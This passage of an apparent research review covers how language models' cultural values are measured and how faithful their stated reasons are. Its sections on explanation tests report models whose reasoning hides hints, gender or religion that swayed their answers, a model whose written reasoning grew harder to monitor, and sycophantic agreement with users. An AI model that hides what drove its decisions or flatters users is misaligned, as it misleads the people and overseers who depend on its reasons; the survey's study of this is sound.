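The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs where it could be calculated. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

The "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, so the ratio can be high simply because the models agree. If all twelve rated the justifiability of abortion at about 8 out of 10, and rewording moved each rating by half a point, the ratio would probably exceed 1, but every model would be far from a country whose average was 2. The result is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another, but a much weaker reason to doubt the finding that they all lean the same way.

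Questionnaires have other weaknesses. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) questions the assumption that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) finds that models' answers about cultural identity and national pride are more consistent than people's. The human data used for comparison also has weaknesses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that, outside advanced post-industrial democracies, the World Values Survey's scales may not measure the same thing in different countries.

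Three language models also followed local customs less often when giving advice than when choosing an answer from a list. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 short scenarios from published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which Indonesians do not usually open straight away. When the prompt named the country, the models picked the documented custom from two options 76% to 87% of the time. When they gave advice in their own words, only 58% to 75% of the answers fitted the custom. Two other models judged the advice, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

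When no country was named, the models' free-form advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. The models were treating the customs of English-speaking countries as normal, much as Teresa's lender could treat the national average as normal, so a user in Jakarta has to supply context that a user in Sydney can leave out.

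Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied real conversations instead of test questions in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each answer, counting any normative consideration, stated or implied, that seemed to guide the answer. It found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), and the rare ones included filial piety. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content, and it stated its own values more explicitly when it resisted.

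These counts show which considerations come up, but not which one takes priority when two conflict. The assistant's advice about Elena might be labelled "patient autonomy" and "compassion for family", and the tally would count each once. Finding the ranking requires cases in which the values conflict, such as several versions of Elena's story that differ only in what she or her family wants. The study also covers only one company's product, and it used Claude to label Claude's own responses. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

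### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

A linear probe is a small classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) builds probes for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six categories in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory. For each category, it takes sentences on that theme and matched neutral sentences, and averages each sentence's activations into a list of 2,048 numbers. It then learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the moral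 sentences from the neutral ones, and these weights form the direction. This gives 96 directions for each model, one for each category at each of 16 layers.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the categories correspond to clearly separable directions. It also finds that models learn a structure resembling human moral judgments during pretraining, when they only predict text and no rater has yet compared their answers.

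A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but the model may not use it. Teresa's lender recorded whether each applicant was an immigrant, and a probe of its files would have found this easily, but its formula ignored the entry. A model trained on thousands of novels will probably distinguish loyalty from betrayal, whatever advice it gives.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher adds some amount of it to the activations while the model is answering:

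new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Suppose the assistant advised telling Elena, but switched to consulting her son when a "loyalty" direction was added, and that adding a random direction of the same size did not cause this switch. This would show that the loyalty direction can affect the advice, but not that the assistant normally relies on it, because a large change may put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. Removing the direction in an ordinary case would better test whether the assistant relies on it. A simpler alternative to steering is to describe the desired character in the instructions. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares the two methods on a Norwegian moral questionnaire.

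With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what they mean. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. For any one text, almost all the *a*'s are zero. This sparsity is meant to help the autoencoder separate concepts, because a single unit in a network often helps represent several unrelated ones. Someone then has to work out what each feature means. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this: reading the texts that activate the feature most, and changing the feature to see how the output changes.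 *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that the list of features may be incomplete.

### Cultural knowledge that a model has but does not use

Arif and colleagues used these tools to study why models give bad advice about a country's customs. Their prompts named the country and then stated a false custom, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of answers that fit the real custom fell from 58% to 18% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 63% to 16% in Gemma 3 12B and from 75% to 43% in Qwen 3.5 27B. The answers alone could not show whether a model had never learned the custom or whether the false statement had overridden what it had learned.

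To find out, they left the false statement in the prompt but kept the model from using it while writing its answer. In cases that the model had answered correctly when given only the country, blocking the statement raised the share of correct answers from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. The models had kept the knowledge, but the statement had overridden it. Blocking the statement in only a few middle layers produced most of the effect. Qwen's design did not allow this kind of blocking, but erasing the statement from its activations had a similar result.

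The study also found that a feature can predict Qwen's answers while having little effect on them. A probe of Qwen's activations just before it answered predicted whether it would stick to the real custom, with a score of 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One sparse autoencoder feature scored between 0.83 and 0.87 by itself, which suggested that it kept Qwen from yielding. But when Arif and colleagues switched it on, the share of answers that stuck to the real custom rose only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off made no difference. An explanation that named this feature as the reason for Qwen's answers would have seemed well supported but been wrong about almost all of them.

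How the prompt presented the false custom mattered far more. When it attributed the custom to a guide to local customs, no model gave correct advice more than 7.5% of the time. When the user added a doubt about it, Llama gave correct advice 43% of the time, Gemma 60% and Qwen 91%. Suppose Elena's hospital gave its assistant a handbook on patients' cultures that wrongly said Korean families never let doctors tell a patient she is dying. The assistant might well repeat this as fact, even if its network contained better information.

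Additional training on examples that corrected false customs helped the models give the right advice 85% to 93% of the time when someone stated a false custom, but it made them 5 to 7 points worse at following true ones. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community, as Elena's son might.

The experiments tested three fairly small models in English and used one reference work to define each country's customs. Larger commercial models may be harder to mislead. The experiments also tested knowledge of customs, and a model can learn that many families protect a dying relative from hearing the prognosis but still give that duty no weight.

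### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures the effect that an activation has on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* The term "global workspace" refers to a theory of human consciousness. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but the search for values does not depend on whether it holds.

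The lens accounts for a concept's effect on outputs when it reads the concept, whereas a probe needs a separate steering experiment to test that effect. The lens also does not require researchers to write labelled examples of loyalty or care. If it showed "lawsuit" while the assistant was writing about Elena's dignity, an investigator would have reason to doubt the stated explanation.

A value might also shape advice without the model ever coming close to expressing it. Bownds's summary describes most of a model's processing as automatic and outside this workspace. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it shows what an activation usually does, which may differ from what it did in Elena's case.

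### How preference data carry values

Developers commonly adjust a pretrained model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. It learns from raters' choices between two answers, *a* and *b*, by giving each answer a score *r* and assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers *a*. Suppose answer *a* advises telling Elena that she is dying, answer *b* advises leaving it to her family, and 70% of raters prefer *a*. Setting the formula equal to 0.7 and solving for the gap gives

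r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Inspecting the combined model's score gap of 0.85 can't show why the raters split. They might all have found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards telling her, or they might have come from two groups with opposite views. For example, if 90% of 600 raters in one group and 40% of 400 in the other preferred *a*, the total would also be 700 out of 1,000. Separate reward models for the two groups would have gaps of 2.20 and −0.41, so the second group's model would give a higher score to leaving the news to the family.

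Training can then shrink the minority view further. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × r)

Here β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split of 70 to 30. With β = 5, the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. The assistant then advises telling Elena almost 99% of the time, although three in ten raters thought it should not.

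The choice of answers to compare also matters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, this kind of reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose a third answer is to ask Elena how much she wants to know. 60% of the raters rank the answers "tell her", "ask her", "leave it to the family", and 40% rank them "ask her", "leave it to the family", "tell her". The average scores are 1.2 for telling, 1.4 for asking and 0.4 for leaving it to the family, so asking wins. Without the family option, which nobody ranked first, telling beats asking by 60% to 40%. Whoever decides which answers the raters see can therefore change which one the model learns to prefer, without changing anybody's opinion.

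### Values that no rater expressed

Christian and colleagues found that reward models get values from the language models they are built on as well as from raters, so an auditor who examined only the raters would miss a source. The ten reward models they studied were built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score that each reward model gave to every possible one-word answer.

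Models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and models built on Llama to words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success". The preferences overlapped, though. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers had five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma group, and 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words for the Llama group. But when one developer used the same preference data to train a model on each base, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

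Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, including versions that had only been pretrained. They also trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data, and the difference was surprisingly durable. A developer who chooses a base model therefore also chooses some values, probably without noticing. Meta and Google are both American, so the developers' nationality can't explain the difference. However, one-word answers are very different from medical advice, and a model that prefers the word "love" won't necessarily side with Elena's family.

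### Recovering principles from preference data

Some researchers try to turn a set of preferences back into principles that people can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for finding a short list of principles, called a constitution, that would reproduce raters' choices between two answers.

1. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices.
2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
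3. It tests how well each principle accounts for the raters' choices and discards those that do badly.
4. A language model applies the remaining principles to the pairs, and the share of its choices that match the raters' is the agreement score.

In Elena's case, the resulting principle might be "Select the response that gives a competent patient the truth". Her son could argue with that sentence, but not with a reward score. However, the principle is inferred from raters' choices and may not be the reason for them. Raters may have preferred the frank answer because it was shorter, and if frank answers in the data were usually shorter, a principle about length would fit their choices equally well.

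The agreement score can also hide disagreement between raters. If 1,000 people judged the same pair and split 70 to 30, a constitution could match at most 70% of them, because it has to pick one answer. A reader might take the low score as a sign of badly written principles. The required format also limits what a principle can express. The prompts in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) limit each principle to 20 words and require it to begin "Select the response that". A later step can add exceptions, but it is hard to state in 20 words when a family's wishes should outweigh a patient's.

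*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to break down the answers that raters compared into readable features, then finds which features predict the raters' choices. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in each of six datasets. One concept was whether an answer had several paragraphs and used headings, so raters' taste in layout may shape a model alongside their moral views.

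The method also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters expressed, and *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies this distinction to seven datasets. The distinction is useful for an audit across cultures. If both answers in every medical pair recommend telling the patient, raters from Seoul and Los Angeles may seem to agree about disclosure even though they never had to choose between disclosing and withholding. An auditor who knew this could collect new comparisons before concluding what the raters value.

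### Whose vocabulary names the values

Most of these methods eventually need a person or model to name the values, and the names they choose reflect their cultural vocabulary. Moral Foundations Theory, for example, has no category for a son's duty to his dying mother, so a researcher might file it under loyalty, authority or care. If her example sentences about loyalty were mostly about teams and countries, the probe could miss this duty, and she might conclude that the assistant doesn't represent it.

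A sparse autoencoder postpones this problem because its features start without names. But it has so many features that researchers often use another language model to name them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o described features inside a reward model. It described one as representing ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. Someone who believes that medical news should be shared with the whole family might read the same texts and describe the feature as a preference for excluding relatives.

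Defenders of these methods can reply that other people can test a label. For example, Arif and colleagues' feature in Qwen tracked whether the model was about to depart from what the prompt stated, true or false. Because it was often active when Qwen rejected a false custom, it could have been labelled "detects false customs". But it was also active on 65% of the answers that failed to follow a true custom, and on only 17% of those that followed one. That was enough to reject the label without settling whose moral vocabulary was correct. This reply is weaker for labels like "respect", since people from different cultures may disagree about which answers are respectful, and someone would also have to judge the results of steering.

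Another reply is that some findings barely depend on labels. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma directly by ranking about 85,000 words and word fragments by how much more strongly one model favoured them than the other did. "Freedom" ranked at one end and "Love" near the other, and the comparison needed no dictionary of values. Arif and colleagues measured how far a model's activations moved when the prompt named a country. Naming the United States moved them least in all three models, which identified the models' default country without anyone having to name a value. Researchers still chose the questions, though, and asking in English for one word that names the greatest thing ever is not culturally neutral.

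The objection therefore weakens claims that a value is absent more than claims that something has an effect. If an audit lists twenty values but not family duty, the auditor may have had no word for it. She could reduce this risk by showing readers in several countries the texts that activate a feature, without the existing label, and publishing the names they give it. If the names differed, this would show that people with different values understand the feature differently.

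An investigator could study Elena's case almost without naming values by asking "what if" questions, as Huang and Grote propose. She would remove the family's request from this and many similar cases and check whether the advice changed. She would not need access to the network, since Arif and colleagues found that blocking a statement inside a model had almost the same effect as leaving it out of the prompt. If the advice never changed, the son's request had not affected it, whatever name people gave the duty behind the request. Looking inside the network could then help to show whether the assistant had represented the request and overridden it, or had barely represented it.

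## Tests of the reasons language models give for their own answers

When Elena's son disputed the assistant's stated reason for its advice, he assumed that the reason was faithful. Researchers test this assumption by checking whether the reasons a model gives match what changes its answers.

### The standard test

Researchers usually test a model's explanation by changing one detail of the prompt, called a cue, and keeping the rest the same. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, and an explanation that does not mention the cue is incomplete.

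Suppose an auditor writes 100 cases like Elena's and runs each twice, once as written and once with a sentence saying that the patient is Buddhist. The advice changes in 40 cases, and in 10 of those the explanation mentions the patient's religion. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 cases don't count, because an explanation doesn't need to mention something that made no difference.

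Language models answer partly at random, so some of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with religion. The auditor can estimate how many by running the unaltered prompts twice. She can also check the direction of the changes. If 35 answers changed from "tell the patient" to "consult the family" and 5 changed the other way, chance is an unlikely cause. A split of 20 and 20 could be due to chance, or religion could have mattered in opposite ways in different cases.

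She also has to decide what counts as a mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) count an explanation that dismisses the detail as irrelevant, but not one that merely repeats it from the prompt. Under that rule, if a model's advice changed with the patient's religion but its explanation said religion was not a factor, the explanation would still count as a mention. A high disclosure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true.

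### Test questions with hints

In one of the first tests of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put hints into multiple-choice questions, for example by showing the model worked examples in which the correct answer was always the same letter. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the hints shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended such tests to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that the Anthropic study found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely produced working that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

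Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small open models. They asked a model a question, then asked it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a different, randomly chosen answer. In other versions, they put the hint in the prompt's metadata or marked an option with black squares. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and a second model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so in at most 20% of these cases for every model and every kind of hint, and the rate was close to zero for the metadata and the squares.

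The rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in their working in about 88% of cases, but in their answers in only about 33%. In 55.4% of cases they acknowledged it in the working but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they acknowledged it in neither. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information.

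Experiments with hints are easy to interpret because a hint such as a black square should not affect the answer to a science question. A doctor, however, may have good reasons to consider a patient's religion. The hint tests therefore show that models' explanations leave out influences on their answers, but they don't measure how often the explanations leave out values.

### Judgments about people

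Turpin and colleagues also used questions closer to value judgments. Each described two people without giving enough information to choose between them, then added weak evidence that a model could cite in place of a stereotype. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) builds a more general test on this idea. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

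Matton and colleagues estimate how much a model's answers shift when each element of a question changes, and how often its explanations cite that element. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the two, so a model scores well if it most often cites the elements that most affect its answers. On 30 questions about social groups, three older models scored 0.75 (GPT-3.5), 0.62 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.56 (GPT-4o), but the margins of error are too wide to rank them confidently.

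One of their findings concerns a hidden value assumption. The researchers described two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man checking the oven and a low-income man asking for help with the measurements, and asked the models who was incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the descriptions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the details about wealth, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the evidence against him was no stronger. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a trained reluctance to judge people in certain social groups. Many people would approve of that reluctance, but it is a value judgment, and the GPT models explained it as a lack of evidence.

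Arcuschin and colleagues automate the search for such influences. A language model reads a small sample of cases and suggests details that might matter. The program then produces versions of many cases with and without each detail, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions shift more in one direction than the other. They call an influence unverbalized if the explanations cite it as a reason in at most 30% of the changed cases, so the influence on the invented assistant, with its disclosure rate of 25%, would count as unverbalized.

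One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application described the applicant as belonging to a minority religion rather than the majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A refused applicant who read the first reply would have seen an ordinary financial reason.

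Some of the hidden influences were closer to culture than to religion or race. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had approval rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher for applications that suggested good English or had a formal tone. An immigrant like Teresa could be denied a loan this way without learning that her English had affected the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on a model they had instructed to favour or penalise particular details and either hide or admit doing so. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and never flagged an admitted one as hidden. However, it can only find influences that a language model suggests, and the rewritten cases may be odd. In the religion example, the Hindu applicant was called Miguel Garcia. The researchers also stress that an influence is not necessarily unfair, and someone else has to judge whether it is.

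### Reasons for moral verdicts

Tests of whether stated reasons match what drives a moral verdict are few, and they measure different things. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts the answer to the altered one, with and without the explanation. The score is

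gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, so the explanations remove 30% of the errors.

Averaged over 18 models, the gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a car should spare, the lowest of seven datasets. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The explanation was misleading, not just incomplete, because anyone who believed it would have predicted that the car would still drive on after the swap.

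One set of artificial dilemmas is not enough to show that models' explanations are generally less faithful on moral questions. If anything, Matton and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Models scored 0.30 to 0.50 for faithfulness on medical licensing exam questions, lower than on the questions about social groups.

Kasat and colleagues put six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The models' justifications broadly matched their choices, but a few models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that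 the researchers associated with lower stages.

That mismatch is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the same choice can rest on reasons from different stages. A doctor might withhold a diagnosis out of respect for custom or out of a principle of mercy. The stages are also not culturally neutral, since they would probably place the son's appeal to family duty below the assistant's appeal to autonomy. The small variation in the justifications is stronger evidence. The average stage differed by only a third of a stage between the dilemmas with the highest and lowest averages. If a model gives much the same kind of reason whatever the question, readers can learn little from that reason about what decided the case.

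*MoReBench* (2025) alters models' written moral reasoning to test whether it influences their choices. The researchers had experts argue for both possible actions in 30 cases, then inserted different content into the reasoning of three open models. This could change the final choice, and the researchers call such reasoning moderately faithful in moral settings. The written reasoning therefore seems to influence the decision rather than just justify it afterward, though it may omit other influences.

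### Verdicts and reasons in different languages

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma about wealthy parents whose son has got his girlfriend pregnant. She is a recovering addict he has dated for six months, and the parents refuse to support her unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given it in Chinese.

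The model's verdict might have changed because it processed the Chinese story differently or because it wrote its reasoning in Chinese. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also gave models English stories with instructions to reason in Chinese, and Chinese stories with instructions to reason in English. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. On average, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of harsh verdicts by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for changing the language of the story. Verdicts tended to be more lenient when both were in Chinese.

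Across languages, the models mostly changed how severely they judged, not which considerations they treated as important. Li and colleagues inferred this from the verdicts rather than the models' stated reasons. The ranking of considerations was similar from one language to another, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers also compared the models' written reasoning when the story stayed in one language and the reasoning changed language. Overall, 19.3% of verdicts flipped, but only 2.9% did in the quarter of cases where the two pieces of reasoning were most alike. Stated reasons and verdicts therefore tended to change together, but some verdicts flipped even when the reasons hardly changed.

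The experiment may exaggerate the effect of language itself. The instruction to reason in Chinese included acting as a native Chinese speaker, which may have prompted some role-play. The reasoning in Chinese was also only about a quarter as long. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that the verdicts of 13 open models differed considerably between Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, while the reasoning behind them was much more alike. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, dominated in five of the six languages. The values that the models associated with a language rarely matched those of its speakers. Someone who asks in Hindi may therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks in English, but the reasons may not be ones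 that other Hindi speakers would give.

Some evidence points to more local reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often referred to China and its policies when asked moral questions in Chinese, even if the question did not mention China. The reasons can also change with what a user reveals about herself. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes work in which models fitted their moral rationalisations to a political identity mentioned in the prompt. Models might do the same for a user who names her religion or home country, but political identity is different from culture. Neither finding shows that the stated reasons produced the verdicts.

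### When a model cites the user's own values

Suppose Elena's son asks the assistant himself, and says first that in his family, children carry bad news for their parents. The assistant replies that because he values family duty, the doctor should speak to him first. It may have adapted its advice to his values, added agreeable wording to advice it would have given anyone, or sided with him because he was the one asking.

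Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users when it shouldn't. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less honest, less independent or less willing to correct the user as a result. Warmth and real agreement do not count. It is hard to tell when a moral answer has become worse, since the son and the doctor disagree about what a good one would be.

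An auditor could avoid judging which of them is right by testing whether the advice follows from the value the assistant cites. She could write 100 cases in which nobody knows what the patient wants, each with one version in which the user stresses family duty and another in which the user stresses the patient's right to know. Suppose the assistant nearly always cites the user's value, but recommends telling the patient directly in 88 of the family-duty versions and 90 of the right-to-know versions. The cited value then made almost no difference to the advice. A disclosure rate would miss this because it measures how often explanations mention real influences, while these explanations claim an influence that hardly existed.

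Now suppose the figures are 30 and 90. The user's statement changed the advice, but the assistant might be siding with the user rather than reasoning from family duty. Under that duty, children who keep bad news from their mother must look after her in return. To test the assistant's reasoning, the auditor adds that these children have not visited for years and do not intend to. Anyone reasoning from family duty would now hesitate to leave the news to them. If the assistant still recommends leaving it to them in about 70 of the 100 cases, it is probably just siding with the user. If the number falls to 20, the assistant is treating the duty as conditional, which is better evidence of adaptation.

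*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes the general form of this test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. The auditor could also keep the value the same and change who is asking, by having the doctor report the son's view.

Another check is how an assistant responds to factual mistakes. The son might wrongly claim that the law forbids doctors to tell a patient she is dying. An assistant that had adapted to his values could respect family duty and still correct him about the law. The test set in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each of a user's claims by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so a grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

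Training may make it easier to see when a model defers to a user. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a trained model reasoned towards the answer it would have given on its own, wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion, and then gave the user's answer. If the assistant did this, the son would at least know that its agreement didn't independently support his view.

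### Why incomplete reasons can still be useful

An explanation can leave something out without being false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that written reasoning compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit most influences. They asked models repeatedly about cases in which the professor's hint had changed the answer. In almost 90% of these cases, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts, so a single explanation often left out the hint because it covered only a selection of the influences. But the other two models stayed below 50%, and more attempts hardly increased mentions of the hint when it was in the metadata or the black squares. A patient's relative usually sees only one explanation, and so may miss an influence that an auditor could find by asking 16 times.

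Mayne and colleagues make a stronger case for these explanations. Across all their datasets, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors in predicting a model's behaviour, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped by about 2 to 4 percentage points more than those written by models from other families that had given the same answer. This small difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. However, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five models making the predictions.

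In their income-prediction task, changes in race, sex or age did not make such failures more likely, which seems to conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues' findings. Both results may be right, because a shift of three or four percentage points in approval rates changes few individual decisions and so has little effect on how predictable they are. Explanations could therefore be a reasonably good guide to individual decisions and still fail to reveal a small, consistent preference across thousands of applicants.

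Elena's son can check even an imperfect reason by asking a "what if" question of the kind Huang and Grote propose. If Elena's competence determined the advice, the advice should stay the same when only her religion is different. If it changes, he has evidence that the stated reason was incomplete, and a complaint that even people who put autonomy first would have to take seriously.

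## Psychological research on how explanations differ between cultures

Even if the assistant's reason is faithful, Elena's son may find a single fact about his mother an odd reason for a decision that involves her family, her doctors and hospital customs. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have compared the explanations that people in different countries give. Almost all of this work is about how people explain one another's behaviour, so applying it to AI requires further argument.

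### Character and circumstances

People often attribute what someone did to her character even when her circumstances would explain it better. The psychologist Lee Ross called this the fundamental attribution error. Joan Miller's 1984 study suggested that this tendency, which had seemed universal, was partly specific to Americans.

According to an article from the Goethe-Institut, Miller compared Protestants in Chicago with Hindus in the southern Indian city of Mysore. The Americans mostly explained other people's behaviour by what those people were like. One answer, quoted in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Culture*, was "That's just the type of person she is". The Indians more often mentioned circumstances, for example that a man was unemployed or that a woman lacked the social power to act differently.

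Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* charts Miller's data with a simple score:

score = person explanations / (person explanations + situation explanations)

Someone who mentions character six times and circumstances four times scores 0.6, and the score leaves out explanations that count as neither. The Americans scored higher than the Indians, and the gap was wider among adults than among children, which fits the idea that people pick up the habit of citing character as they grow up.

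*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) reports three comparisons between Americans and Chinese. Students from the two countries differed in how they explained social events, but not physical events. English-language newspapers attributed crimes more to the criminal's disposition, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to his situation. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents differed in how they weighed personal and situational causes, and in whether they thought a change in the situation might have prevented the murders.

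The survey is relevant to counterfactual explanations. If people from different cultures find different changes natural to imagine, a borrower from one culture may find a counterfactual informative while a borrower from another finds the same one irrelevant.

Other newspaper comparisons found less consistent differences. Lee, Hallahan and Herzog (1996) found fewer explanations by disposition in Hong Kong papers than in American ones, but the gap was smaller in editorials than in sports articles. *News reporting in the West and the East*, which compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*, found a significant difference in reports of adult crime but not in reports of youth crime or media scandals. Culture seems to predict explanations better for some subjects than for others, so results from sports articles are weak evidence of how well it would predict explanations of a loan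 refusal.

### How well the contrast holds up

*Causal Attribution Across Cultures* (Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan, 1999) reviews the research and reports that East Asians, like Westerners, explain behaviour by character, although they think character changes more easily and see a person as part of a broad social context. The two groups' explanations differ mainly because East Asians believe more strongly that context matters. They are therefore less likely than Westerners to attribute behaviour to character when the situation forced it, as long as the constraints are easy to notice. On this account, a designer who wanted to suit East Asian users should add context to an explanation, but would have no reason to remove information about the model.

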